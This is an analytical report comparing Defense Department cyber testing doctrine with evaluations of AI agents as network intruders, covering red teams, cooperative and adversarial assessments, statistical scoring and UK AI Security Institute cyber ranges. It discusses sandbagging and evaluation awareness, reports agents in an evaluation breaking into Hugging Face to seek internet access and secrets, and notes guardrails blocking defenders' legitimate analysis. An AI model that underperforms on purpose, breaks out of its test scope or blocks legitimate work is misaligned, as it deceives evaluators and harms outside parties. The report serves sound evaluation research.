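# Defense Department cyber testing doctrine as a model for assessing AI intrusion agents

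## What does the Defense Department test, and what do AI cyber evaluations test?

The US Defense Department tests how well its weapons, networks and business systems withstand attacks through their software and data links. Testers search a system for weaknesses, attack it using a real adversary's methods, and record the effects on the people who depend on it. In an AI cyber evaluation, a much newer practice, an AI developer or government institute connects a language model to software tools and measures how far it gets in breaking into a target computer system. A model that uses tools in a loop to carry out many steps towards a goal is called an AI agent.

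Defense Department cyber tests and AI cyber evaluations both need an attacker, a target and a verdict. The Department has spent much longer working out how to run such tests, so its procedures are a natural place to look for a model. But the Department uses the attacker as a tool for judging the target, while AI evaluators judge the attacker. The *system under test*, meaning the thing whose performance is being judged, is therefore a weapon or network in defense testing and the agent in AI evaluation.

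Since September 2025 the Defense Department has also called itself the Department of War, and its newer documents use that name. This report uses "Defense Department."

### Who does what in a defense test

The program office, the team that develops and buys a system, does not attack its own product, but much of the testing depends on it. Under the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), the manual for testing during engineering, the office's program manager must set up a cyber working group of engineers, operators, intelligence specialists and testers before the first request for proposals goes out to industry. The manager also pays for realistic test equipment, including items that testers may destroy, and logs every deficiency in a Department database. Testers must be independent of the developers, and when a contractor runs its own cyber tests, the government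 at least observes them.

Developmental testing is meant to find and fix technical faults. Operational testing judges whether a production-like system works in its mission, with real users and under realistic conditions. Each military service has a separate operational test agency that plans and runs these operational tests. The Navy's is the Operational Test and Evaluation Force, or OPTEVFOR. The agencies write their own working rules under the Department's. OPTEVFOR's *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025) is the fourth version since May 2020, and OPTEVFOR wrote the third partly to keep up with changes in higher-level policy.

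The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, a Senate-confirmed official, oversees the agencies, approves the operational test plans of major programs, and reports on the results. The Department abbreviates both the official and the office as DOT&E. Amy Henninger became operational test director on March 23, 2026, according to her official DOT&E biography, *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*. She inherited an office that the Secretary of Defense had ordered in May 2025 to drop functions that no statute required and to cut civilian staff. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes simplified some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programs.

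In the Defense Department's operational tests, a red team plays the enemy. The National Security Agency certifies these teams, and US Cyber Command accredits them to attack Department networks. The network's real defenders, the security staff who watch for intrusions and respond to them, also take part. In DOT&E's *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2014), J. Michael Gilmore, then the director, wanted to include both the defenders on site and those who monitor the network from elsewhere. If the defenders miss the intrusion, the testers record that as a test result.

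Gilmore defined the system under test broadly, to cover its hardware and software, its operators and maintainers, and their training and tactics. He assigned everything the system would encounter in use to the operational environment, including connected networks, their defenders and "representative cyber threats". He thus treated the attacker like missile or artillery fire, which he named among the threats that operational tests had represented for decades. Testers must reproduce the attacker faithfully because the system will face it, but they do not grade the attacker's performance.

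### The mission as the measure

Gilmore said the purpose of the testing was to evaluate "the ability of a unit equipped with a system to support assigned missions". The operational guidebook that the Department issued in February 2025 likewise calls for finding out whether a unit can carry out its mission while under cyberattack. A break-in alone doesn't show this, so testers have to trace it to a loss that a commander would notice. DOT&E wanted that loss expressed in the performance measures already used for the system, so that the effect of a cyberattack on a radar could be compared with the effect of a sandstorm.

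Sarah Standard, the cybersecurity deputy in the Department's developmental test office, illustrates the reasoning with an invented case in her briefing *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025). An emergency dispatch system has a central cloud service, a gateway in each vehicle and a terminal for the crew. Its missions are communication, fleet management and emergency response management. The gateway listens to the vehicle's internal network, which cannot check who sent a message, so any well-formed message gets in. An attacker could use that opening to cut the navigation data between gateway and terminal, which would remove the display of real-time locations. Standard rates the impact high because dispatchers who cannot see their vehicles cannot manage the fleet. The same flaw would matter far less in a component that no mission relied on.

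### How the rules reached their present form

The procedure for operational tests largely dates from 2014, when Gilmore's memorandum replaced earlier guidance and its "six-step" process with two stages. In the cooperative assessment, testers have full access and the help of the system's owners. In the adversarial assessment, a red team attacks a defended system during its mission. The director's office reissued the procedures in April 2018. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity OT&E*, which explains how to write the reissued procedures into a program's test plan, kept both stages and specified that the information for each could come from a series of events or a single test.

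Alongside the memoranda, the Department of Defense had a guidebook for all cyber testing, first issued in July 2015 and later revised as Version 2.0, Change 1 (Department of Defense, 2020). It had six phases, which were separate from the six steps that Gilmore had just abolished. The first two phases analyzed the system's security requirements and its attack surface, meaning every point at which an attacker could touch the system. Two rounds of developmental testing followed, one cooperative and one adversarial, and then the two operational assessments. The developmental and operational test offices still presented the six phases in a joint briefing in June 2023 (Department of Defense, 2023).

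Since then the two offices have revised their rules separately. A webinar notice from the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), which trains the Department's buyers, announced that the six phases and their vocabulary would be dropped and that a new developmental manual and guidebook would appear in spring 2024. The guidebook, Version 3, did not appear until June 2025. A month later Standard put "No more six phases" on a slide, while the manual was still unsigned. The manual did not take effect until February 25, 2026. It replaces the phases with a repeating cycle of planning, preparing, executing, evaluating and reporting, in which the developers fix what the testers find and the testers try again. Cooperative and adversarial methods both remain, but the Department of War now allows testers to combine them in one event.

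The Defense Department issued separate new rules for operational testing in December 2024, consisting of an instruction, DoDI 5000.98, and a set of manuals. The most important manual for cyber testing is DoDM 5000.99, which covers "full spectrum" survivability, meaning a system's ability to survive cyberattack as well as missiles and other threats. The February 2025 guidebook explains how to carry out the cyber part of this testing. The director's office issued it as interim guidance until joint developmental and operational guidance could replace it.

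That joint guidance does not seem to have arrived. In July 2025 Standard listed an online guidebook for all cyber testing as a future project, and no public successor to the interim guidebook has appeared since. The Department of War's 2026 developmental manual does not replace the interim guidebook, because it expressly keeps the requirement for operational testing. The Department's *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), which set new rules for testing offensive cyber tools in July 2026, still cites DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM 5000.99 as governing. After twenty months, the interim guidebook appears to be the current one.

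DOT&E's policy web page marks DoDI 5000.89, issued in 2020, as superseded by DoDI 5000.98, but both of the Department's 2026 issuances still rely on the older instruction. Most likely, the operational testing rules moved to the new instruction and the developmental testing rules stayed in the older one.

| Document | Date | Subject | Standing in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM 5000.99 | December 2024 | Operational testing; survivability against cyber and other threats | In force |
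| Operational cyber guidebook | February 2025 | Conduct of operational cyber tests | Interim, no public successor |
| Developmental cyber guidebook, Version 3 | June 2025 | Advice on developmental cyber tests | Current |
| DoWM 5000.103 | February 2026 | Developmental cyber testing | In force |
| DoWI 3600.03 | July 2026 | Testing of the Department's own offensive cyber tools | In force |

Unlike the rules described above, the rules for offensive tools treat the attack tool as the system under test. They apply to the Department's cyber weapons and to the software that gains access for them, including any code whose decision logic causes an attack effect, whether or not that logic uses AI. They exclude publicly available software that the Department has not modified. Testers examine, among other things, how easily a target would detect the tool, whether anyone could trace it back, and what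 harm it might do to bystanders. An AI evaluator could borrow this list of topics but not the measurements, because the Department keeps its guidebook of standards and metrics on a site for authorized users. The tests also serve a different customer, a military commander who has already decided to want the tool and needs confidence that it will work.

### The parts of an AI cyber evaluation

By contrast, AI developers and government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute usually test general-purpose models, which were not built as weapons, to find out how effective they would be as weapons.

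A language model by itself only produces text. To make it an agent, the evaluator connects it to a program that turns some of its text into commands, runs them on a computer and returns the output so that the model can produce the next command. The loop ends when the agent succeeds, stops, or uses up its budget of time or computation. The evaluator chooses the instructions, budget and tools, all of which affect the score. The tools may include a command line, network scanners and programs that take compiled software apart. Evaluators call getting a model to perform as well as it can *elicitation*. It is a constant source of doubt because a low score can come from a weak model or a poor set-up, and evaluators cannot tell which from the score alone.

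AI cyber evaluations use targets of several sizes. The smallest are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent must recover a secret string, the flag, hidden in a deliberately flawed program or website. Other tasks use real software with a publicly disclosed security flaw that the agent has to trigger or exploit. The largest common targets are emulated networks, which are isolated sets of machines where the agent must break in, collect passwords or other credentials, and move from one computer to the next until it reaches a final goal.

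Each kind of target needs a success criterion that a program can check. For a puzzle, the criterion is whether the agent submits the right string. For a known vulnerability, the evaluator must decide whether crashing the software is enough or the agent has to take control of it, which is usually much harder. On an emulated network, all-or-nothing scoring ignores partial progress. An agent with a 90% chance of completing each of ten sequential steps completes all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9^10), so evaluators often also record how many steps it reached.

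The same agent may succeed at a task once and fail the next time, because models generate text partly by chance. Evaluators therefore repeat the run and report a success rate, which is imprecise when there are few runs. Three successes in ten attempts give an estimate of 30%, but a standard 95% interval runs from about 11% to about 60%. Even no successes in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate of roughly one in four. A real attacker may also be able to retry. If attempts are independent and each succeeds 10% of the time, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is about 88%. Whether that figure applies depends on whether a failed attempt would have alerted someone, which a test against a target without defenders can't show.

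The developer then uses the result to decide about release. Several companies have published frameworks that name levels of cyber ability and the precautions that go with them. If a model reaches such a level, the developer may release it with stronger safeguards (refusal training, classifiers that block dangerous requests, limits on who can have an account), release it only to a restricted set of users, or not release it. A government institute may also test the model before release and share its findings with the developer or the public. Evaluators have to decide whether to test with the safeguards off, which measures what the model can do, or on, which measures what an ordinary user could get out of it. A model that is dangerous without its safeguards may be harmless with them until someone finds a way around them.

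Suppose an evaluator rebuilt Standard's dispatch system on an isolated network and had an agent attack it. The evaluator would count the runs in which the agent took over the vehicle gateway, and would want the gateway to be as hard to break into as the question required. The program office would want to know whether the dispatchers could still find their ambulances. If the agent never got in, the office could treat that as evidence that the gateway was secure only if the agent was a competent attacker.

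## What changes when the attacker is the thing being tested?

Whether an intrusion succeeds depends on the attacker, the target and the defenders. A single result doesn't show how much each contributed, so testers who want to learn about one need to know something about the others beforehand. Defense Department testers therefore try to hold the attacker to a known standard, while AI evaluators hold the target fixed and usually leave the defenders out.

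DoDM 5000.99, the Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), keeps Gilmore's view of the attacker as part of the test environment. It lists the red team among the conditions that testers must represent, alongside jamming, chemical agents, the effects of nuclear weapons and AI-based threats. An AI agent could therefore take part in a defense test as one more hazard, and the testers would have no more reason to grade it than to grade the other hazards.

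*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published comparison of defense testing with AI agents. It reviews 240 documented test practices and identifies eight assumptions about the item under test that agents weaken. For example, testers assume that the item will stay the same between tests, but an agent that keeps a memory may behave differently a week later. The agents in the study help commanders watch a battlefield and choose among options, so they are the system under test, as a weapon usually is. No author seems to have asked how defense practice changes when the agent is the attacker, so the analysis below is an inference from the Department's rules and the AI literature.

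Richard and colleagues usefully divide the case for trusting a system into claims, evidence, and an argument that connects the evidence to the claims. If a program office and an AI evaluator both record three break-ins in ten attempts, they have the same evidence but need different arguments to get from it to a verdict.

### What a failed attack proves

A red team that breaks into a system proves that the system has a weakness, however skilled the team is. If the team is mediocre, its success reflects worse on the system. A failed attack proves much less, because it is evidence of good security only if the team was competent.

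DOT&E has reported that red teams have difficulty degrading critical missions where well-trained staff actively defend a network on "zero trust" principles, which give users and devices no special access just for being inside the network. But DOT&E has also reported that the Department lacks test capabilities comparable to the resources Russia and China devote to attacking it, and that experienced cyber operators are leaving rapidly for private industry. Some of the difficulty may therefore be due to the red teams' limited resources and loss of experienced staff, as well as to the strength of the defense.

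When an agent is being tested, breaking into a trivial target shows little skill. A failed attempt counts against the agent only if somebody could have broken into the target and the evaluator got the agent's best work out of it.

Failure on a test case counts against an agent only where someone has shown that an attack is possible. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reviews ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives an agent an input that triggers a software flaw and asks for a working attack. The best-performing configuration solved 157 of the 898 cases. A triggering input proves that a flaw exists, but attackers cannot turn every flaw into a working attack, so some of the other 741 cases may have no solution.

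The second condition concerns elicitation. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes agents that outside teams built for hacking competitions. One participant spent 17 hours designing an agent, while another team spent about 500. An evaluator who stops after 17 hours doesn't know how much further work would have improved the agent.

An attacker's success depends on information as well as effort. In an experiment by Fang and colleagues that Siddik cites, GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of critical, publicly disclosed vulnerabilities when it had their descriptions and 7% when it did not. The two figures describe different attackers. A defense tester can ignore this distinction because the aim is to find the holes, and it hardly matters who found them first. The Department therefore expects the test team to use the results of earlier security scans. Giving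 an AI agent the same results changes what the evaluation measures, because the agent no longer has to find those holes itself.

### Putting skill and difficulty on one scale

A simple model makes the reversal easier to see. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability 1/(1+exp(−(a−d))), where *a* is the attacker's skill and *d* is the target's difficulty. An attacker whose skill equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. With a lead of one point, the attacker succeeds about 73% of the time, and with a lead of two points, about 88%. The difference a−d is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. This is the Rasch model, which statisticians use to rate exam candidates and exam questions together.

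Suppose we set a human team's skill at 2. The number is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every skill and difficulty doesn't change the predictions. The team breaks into a target in 8 of 10 attempts, so its odds of success are 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so the target's difficulty *d* is 2 − 1.386, or about 0.61.

An agent now attacks the same target and succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts. The natural logarithm of 3/7 is −0.847, so the agent's skill is the target's difficulty, 0.614, minus 0.847, or about −0.23. Without the human team's result, the evaluator would know only that the agent's skill was 0.85 below the target's difficulty, which could mean a strong agent facing a very hard target or a weak agent facing an easy one.

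If the human team had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, we would use the team's skill, which is still 2, to estimate the system's difficulty, *d*. The estimate would be about 2.85, and the program office would have learned that its system was fairly hard to break into.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the agent's skill. The earlier 95% interval for 3 successes in 10, about 11% to 60%, corresponds to values of *a* from about −1.5 to 1.0. That range treats *d* as known, but *d* was also estimated from only ten attempts. A standard approximation that allows for chance in both sets of attempts widens the range to roughly −2.3 to 1.8. The evaluator could conclude that the agent was probably weaker than the human team, but could say little about how much weaker.

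The same arithmetic shows the limits of what testers can conclude from failed red team attacks. Suppose a team with a skill of 2 fails in all ten of its attempts. Its true success rate could still be as high as 28%, so *d* is at least about 2.95. An enemy with a skill of 4 would break into a target at that lower limit about 74% of the time. If the testers had overrated the team and its real skill was 0, *d* could be as low as 0.95, and the enemy would succeed about 95% of the time. This is why DOT&E's worry about Russia and China matters so much when interpreting a clean test result.

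AI researchers already use models of this kind. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark that emphasizes defensive security work, fitted a Rasch model to the results of eleven agents that each attempted 250 tasks four times. Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra formed a top group with overlapping intervals. On a task of median difficulty, the model predicted success rates of 77% for that group, 61% for the two agents below it and 42% for the other five. It also predicted that even the strongest agent would fail 66 of the tasks more than half the time. But the difficulty ratings come from the agents' own results, so they only measure how hard the tasks were for these eleven. If none of them ever solved a task, the results cannot show whether it was slightly too hard or impossible.

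*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organization METR, sets a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the time humans need for it and then estimates only the agent's ability. An agent's score therefore doesn't depend on which other agents took the test. The paper reports ability as a "time horizon", the length of task that the agent completes half the time, which was about 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1 model.

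An AI agent's estimated time horizon depends on which humans set the times. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* estimated agents' horizons on hacking challenges, using the median participant's time from first opening a challenge to submitting the flag. The estimates changed depending on what percentage of the top human teams counted as experts. A certified red team looks like a more consistent baseline, but only if someone has measured the team's own skill.

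### What the scale leaves out

The model gives each attacker a single skill, although intrusion takes several. An agent might have a skill of 3 at breaking into websites and −1 at moving between computers once inside. On tasks of difficulty 1, it would succeed at about 88% of the website break-ins and 12% of the moves between computers. An evaluator who pooled the results would see a 50% success rate and give the agent a skill of 1, which predicts neither rate.

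The model also treats attempts as independent, so it leaves out learning. A human team that has broken into a network once remembers how and can do it more easily the next time, while an agent that starts each run with an empty memory gets no such benefit. In the worked example, the human team's 8 successes in 10 could partly reflect practice, which would make the target look easier than it was and the agent look worse. Evaluators can reduce the problem by using several human teams or several targets of similar difficulty.

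The model also ignores stealth, treating a noisy break-in that would have alerted security staff as equal to one that nobody noticed. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) is a rare study in which human professionals and AI agents attacked the same live corporate-style network. Its agent program, ARTEMIS, compared favorably with the human participants at a fraction of the cost. But the network's IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions they would otherwise have blocked, so neither the people nor the agents were penalized for being conspicuous. The study also had too few participants for reliable statistical tests.

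Military planners have a tool that accounts for more of these factors, called Cyber Operations Lethality and Effectiveness, or COLE. DOT&E lists it among the tools of the joint program that estimates the effects of the Department's weapons. ARA, which makes COLE, says in *Cyber Operations Lethality and Effectiveness* that the tool models the target network and considers access, stealth and risk along each attack path when it calculates the probability of an effect. Such a calculation needs detailed knowledge of the target, which AI evaluators have for networks they built themselves but an attacker in the field often lacks.

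### How the Department tests its own attackers

The Department's offensive cyber tools are the exception because the attack tool is the system under test. DoDM 5000.99 covers them under "lethality", which for a cyber tool means the ability to produce the required effect on an enemy system and the mission that system supports. Testers must use the tool against a target that represents the class of systems it is meant to defeat, and must assess how much the enemy's awareness and defenses would reduce the effect.

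The manual also covers how many weapons are needed to achieve an effect. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is the number of attempts it needs to break in.

For the details, the manual refers testers to the instruction that is now DoWI 3600.03. The Department of Defense's *Technical Assurance Standard (TAS) for Computer Network Attack (CNA) Capabilities* (2010), a predecessor of that instruction, reissued an earlier directive.

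Rules for testing attackers have not made the tests easy. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon's weapon tester pushes for better assessments of offensive cyber tools* (2021) reported that testers needed better access to advanced cyber expertise and to intelligence about targets and their defenses. In the model's terms, they had an attacker to measure but did not know *d* well enough. DOT&E has separately complained that the Department fields offensive cyber tools without adequate, operationally realistic testing against threats.

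Targets also change. Paul Nakasone, then the head of US Cyber Command, said in a 2019 interview quoted by C4ISRNET, "Our capabilities rarely last six months, let alone six years." A tool's test results stop being valid when the target's owner patches the flaw the tool relies on. An AI agent may stay effective longer because it can look for a new flaw, but its score on a fixed set of targets still predicts its performance on real networks less well each year.

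A military tool usually has an intended class of target, so testers know what kind of target to build. Because a general-purpose model has no intended target, its evaluator has to choose targets across a range of difficulties, and that choice largely determines whether the result looks alarming.

### Which mistakes are costly

The most serious mistake in a defense test is to miss a vulnerability, because the system then goes into service with a flaw that an enemy may find. An AI evaluation goes most seriously wrong when it underestimates the agent, since the developer may then release it with too few safeguards. Both mistakes happen when the attacker in the test performs worse than attackers will outside it.

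The Department can compensate by giving the red team help, such as access or documents that an outsider would need months to obtain, which makes the team less likely to miss a vulnerability. Helping an agent also lowers the risk of underestimating it, but the score then reflects both the agent and the help, so an evaluator has to decide whether a malicious user could supply the same help. Such a user could plainly supply a description of a public vulnerability, but usually not the target's internal network plans.

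Overestimating an attacker also does harm. A red team that exaggerates a weakness wastes engineers' time, and the Department limits this by requiring evidence and a root cause for each successful attack. An evaluator who overestimates an agent may cause its developer to delay or restrict it, and defenders would be among those who lose access. Siddik describes a case from July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. While Hugging Face was investigating, the guardrails on commercial models blocked its analysis of the attackers' commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Evaluators who count every doubtful result as a success for the agent would make such cases more common.

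### Who has a reason to do badly

A red team has no obvious reason to fail on purpose. The program office may hope the red team fails, which is one reason the Department wants independent testers. AI developers have mixed motives because a low score can clear the way for release and a high score can serve as advertising.

The agent itself may also hold back, a problem with no close equivalent in defense testing. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize that it is in a test "evaluation awareness" and its deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". A model may recognize a practice network by its tidy layout, invented company names or a hidden file called "flag". It could respond to such clues without having a secret plan. If its training penalized displays of dangerous skill in situations that looked like tests, it could learn to perform poorly in those situations and normally elsewhere.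 Siddik describes research on sandbagging and related problems as the study of whether observed behavior reflects underlying capability.

Underperformance of this kind would distort a score more than chance does. An agent as skilled as the human team in the worked example has *a* equal to 2 and succeeds 80% of the time when it tries. If it holds back in half its runs, it scores 40%, and the evaluator calculates a skill of about 0.21. Running it 1,000 times instead of ten would only narrow the interval around that incorrect estimate.

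Evaluators therefore have to vary the conditions as well as repeat the runs. They can remove signs of a test, read the agent's records for attacks it abandoned without good reason, or train it further on solved examples and see whether its score jumps. A large jump after little training would suggest the agent already had the skill, but the lack of a jump would be weaker evidence that it didn't, because the training might have been poor.

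An agent can also cheat on its evaluation. According to the preliminary accounts that Siddik reviews, the agents in the Hugging Face case were looking for internet access and secret information that would let them do so. Their scores would not have measured their ability to do the assigned tasks, though breaking into a real company to get the answers is itself evidence of skill.

In Defense Department cyber tests, defenders who expect an attack tend to watch more closely, which makes a system look more secure than it is in ordinary service. DoDM 5000.99 therefore requires test plans to describe how testers will assess what the defenders knew before the attacks. Test awareness can also make an AI intrusion agent look safer than it is, because an agent that recognizes a test and holds back appears less capable.

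### What it means to fix a finding

A defense test is supposed to lead to repairs. DoDM 5000.99 requires the program manager to provide resources for fixing what testers find and for retesting. Under the OPTEVFOR handbook, the Navy's testers decide whether to retest a system by asking whether the program office has corrected the deficiencies, whether changes have opened new attack paths, and whether new threats have appeared. If all the answers are no, they may not need to retest, and a verdict of "Not Cyber Survivable" carries forward.

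Repairing the flaw that an AI agent exploited leaves the agent as capable as before and the evaluator with one fewer usable target. On a live network, the repair is still worth making because it benefits the owner.

The developer has to change the model or access to it, either by adding safeguards or by trying to remove the skill with further training. The evaluator then has to retest the model both with and without the safeguards, because testing only with them on cannot show whether the skill was removed or just blocked.

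OPTEVFOR's questions about retesting apply fairly well to AI agents. An evaluator can ask whether the developer has changed the model, whether better tools or prompting methods have appeared, and whether the targets that matter have changed. A finding that an agent *can* break into a certain kind of network holds until the developer changes the model or defenders improve such networks, but a finding that it *cannot* may expire as soon as someone builds better tools around the same model. For command systems, Richard and colleagues recommend defining the conditions under which aging evidence expires and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. An evaluator could include expiry conditions and name a responsible person in every report that an agent failed.

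## How does a cooperative test followed by an adversarial one work, and can AI evaluation copy it?

A red team's failure to break in is weak evidence that a system is secure. The Defense Department strengthens that evidence by running a cooperative assessment before the adversarial one.

The February 2025 guidebook lists the required data for each assessment separately. According to OPTEVFOR, the guidebook incorporates and expands the director's earlier procedures, so the lists in DOT&E's 2014 memorandum still give a good idea of what testers collect.

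### The cooperative assessment

OPTEVFOR gives the testers full access to the system, and the program office pays for experts on the system to work alongside them. Planning starts at least nine months before the test, or more than twelve months before for a warship or a global communications network. The slowest part is collecting documents, which include network diagrams, address lists, firewall rules, software versions, technical manuals and the results of earlier tests. An enemy would have to steal most of this information or work it out from outside.

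A planner uses the documents to identify the critical components, those whose failure or corruption would harm the mission. The planner asks the system's experts what would happen if each component slowed down, stopped or passed on false data, then traces routes to those components from every place where an attacker could get a foothold. In Standard's dispatch system, one route would run from the vehicle's internal network through the gateway to the crew's terminal.

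The testers then inspect equipment, interview staff, scan the system, try to crack passwords and attack the weaknesses they find. In 2014, DOT&E wanted them to record each technique's starting point, whether it worked, how long it took and how difficult it was. The difficulty grades were coarse. Low meant that someone without training or material support could carry out the technique, medium meant that an attacker needed some of both, and high meant that only an attacker with the best training and ample support, such as a state, could do it.

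DOT&E asked for the system's operators and administrators to take part in the cooperative assessment, but it listed the network's defenders only for the adversarial one. The cooperative assessment therefore shows which attacks are possible but gives little evidence of which ones the defenders would notice. The Navy uses the cooperative results to judge how well the system prevents attacks, and collects most of its evidence on containment and recovery later.

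### The adversarial assessment

OPTEVFOR uses findings from the cooperative test to write "attacker storyboards", outlines of how a particular kind of enemy could get from a starting position to a harmful effect. Planners set objectives, such as gaining access, keeping it and moving to other parts of the system, and the red team chooses its own methods. Meanwhile, the unit carries out a representative mission over a network with normal traffic.

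Testers time the attack and the response to it. DOT&E's list of measures includes how long the defenders took to detect each intrusion, what alerted them, what they did about it and how long the unit took to restore lost functions. Testers also measure how much mission performance drops. When measuring this directly would be unsafe or impractical, independent experts rate the effect as minor, major or severe.

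Suppose a red team corrupts the dispatch system's navigation data at 10:00. At 10:25 a dispatcher notices that the vehicles on the map have stopped moving, at 10:50 administrators disconnect the gateway, and at 11:40 live locations return. The testers would record 25 minutes to detect the attack, another 25 to contain it, and 100 minutes without reliable locations. They would also note that a user caught the attack without a security alert.

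The red team doesn't try to exploit everything that the cooperative assessment found. OPTEVFOR warns that the storyboards may cover only some of the possible attack chains, and that the test often causes less damage than the written findings describe because its red team will not carry out destructive attacks. A serious finding from the cooperative assessment therefore remains serious even if the adversarial assessment does little damage.

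### Why the cooperative assessment comes first

A real enemy may study a target for months, while a red team has limited time with it. DOT&E allowed the red team to use as many of the cooperative findings as it needed if it had too little opportunity to do its own reconnaissance or might otherwise miss a critical vulnerability. These findings help the team act more like an enemy who has studied the target. OPTEVFOR goes further and treats reconnaissance for the red team as a standard function of the cooperative assessment.

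Testing in this order also gives the program office time to make repairs. DOT&E told the test agencies to share the cooperative findings so that engineers could correct the faults. The red team can then attack the repaired system. If the red team went first, it might spend its time on a default password that a routine check would have caught.

The Navy prefers to hold both assessments on the same equipment. If the cooperative assessment takes place in a laboratory and the adversarial one on a ship, the testers have to confirm that the laboratory findings hold on board before using them, which makes the ship test longer.

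Some Navy tests stop after a cooperative assessment. When the fleet needs a system quickly, OPTEVFOR may run a shortened version and report only the weaknesses in the system's ability to prevent attacks. Commanders then get a list of weaknesses but no evidence of how the crew would cope if an attacker exploited them.

### Starting positions and white cards

The storyboards use three types of attacker. An insider has legitimate access, such as a user account. A nearsider can get physically or electronically close to the system but has no account on it. An outsider has neither and must come in through an external connection. For the dispatch system, the insider might be a dispatcher, the nearsider a mechanic who can plug a laptop into a vehicle, and the outsider someone attacking the cloud service over the internet.

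As of October 2025, the Navy's OPTEVFOR red team could only work on site because it had not yet built and accredited the equipment for remote operations. To simulate an outside attacker, it had to have another certified team carry out remote attacks on its behalf.

If a red team cannot get past the cloud service, the testers learn that the service is strong but nothing about the gateway behind it. They can then issue a white card, a simulated event that lets the test continue, such as giving the team an account on the gateway. DOT&E allowed white cards when the team could not get in but the testers still wanted to see how the system and its defenders would react, or when the system was too fragile or too important for a real attack. It told testers to use them only when necessary and to record what each card granted and when.

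The Navy uses these records when it rates how serious a weakness is. OPTEVFOR considers what the testers white-carded, along with the credentials, physical access, knowledge and technical skill the attack required. An attack that shuts down the dispatch map is less alarming if the red team started with an administrator's password it could not have obtained itself.

### A two-stage test for an agent

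An AI evaluator could build a similar pair of tests. In an *assisted* test, the agent would receive the network diagram, a list of known flaws, and hints when it got stuck. No defenders would interfere, the developer would switch off the model's safeguards, and the evaluator would give credit for each step. In a *contested* test, the agent would receive only an objective, start where a real attacker would, and face defenders who could lock accounts and disconnect machines.

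If an agent fails the assisted test after a serious attempt at elicitation, it probably can't carry out the attack. If it passes the contested test, it is a threat to networks like the one in the test. An agent that passes the assisted test but fails the contested one is harder to judge, because the evaluator has both withheld information and added defenders, and either change could have stopped the agent.

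The evaluator can separate the effects of information and defense by testing all four combinations. Suppose the agent succeeds in 9 of 10 runs with full information and no defenders, 7 of 10 when only the information is withheld, and 3 of 10 when only active defenders are added. Defenders then appear to be the bigger obstacle for this agent, though ten runs per condition leave wide margins of error. The agent's safeguards should stay off in all four conditions, and the evaluator could repeat the test against active defenders with them on.

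### What the AI Security Institute has tested

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published results on a series of increasingly difficult simulated networks. AISI says experts built these networks with vulnerabilities arranged into a chain of attacks, which begins once the attacker has network access. In Defense Department terms, AISI gives the agent a white card for the initial break-in.

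AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, is a simulated corporate network with a 32-step attack. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. These ranges resemble a cooperative assessment because no defenders respond to the attack. AISI acknowledged in April 2026 that it did not penalize Mythos Preview for setting off alarms and could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

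AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, comes closer to an adversarial assessment. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps and did not deliberately include a route to the goal. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network has separate corporate, management and research sections, and its protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic. The agent started on an attack machine with network access but no credentials for the Windows network. AISI told it to recover the password hash (the scrambled form that Windows stores) of the research section's main administrator, and gave it no other help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

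Zero Energy combines features of both Defense Department assessments. The agent received as little information as an outsider would have, but it faced only automated protection on individual computers, with no security staff or AI system responding to the intrusion. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design, said the results were no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

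| Test | Starting position | Defense during the attack | Result recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy adversarial assessment | Insider, nearsider or outsider, with white cards if needed | The system's own defenders | Times to detect, respond and recover; effect on the mission |
| The Last Ones | Initial network access | None active | Completion and progress through 32 steps |
| Cooling Tower | Initial network access | None active | Completion of 7 steps |
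| Zero Energy | Network access, no Windows credentials | Automated protection, nobody responding | Recovery of one administrator's password hash |

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy is hard to interpret without an assisted test. The two Astra models' success proved that an attack was possible, but it doesn't show what GPT-5.6 Sol lacked. AISI could give the older model the Astra models' discoveries one at a time to see which one lets it finish.

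### Finding the step where an agent fails

AISI already gives a form of partial credit. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reproduces a chart of how far each model got through The Last Ones, by step and by milestone, as it used more computation. This is more informative than a list of completed runs, but if an agent always stops at step 12, the evaluator learns nothing about its ability at steps 13 to 32. Reaching step 16 also doesn't mean that an agent is half as capable as one that finishes, because the steps may differ greatly in difficulty.

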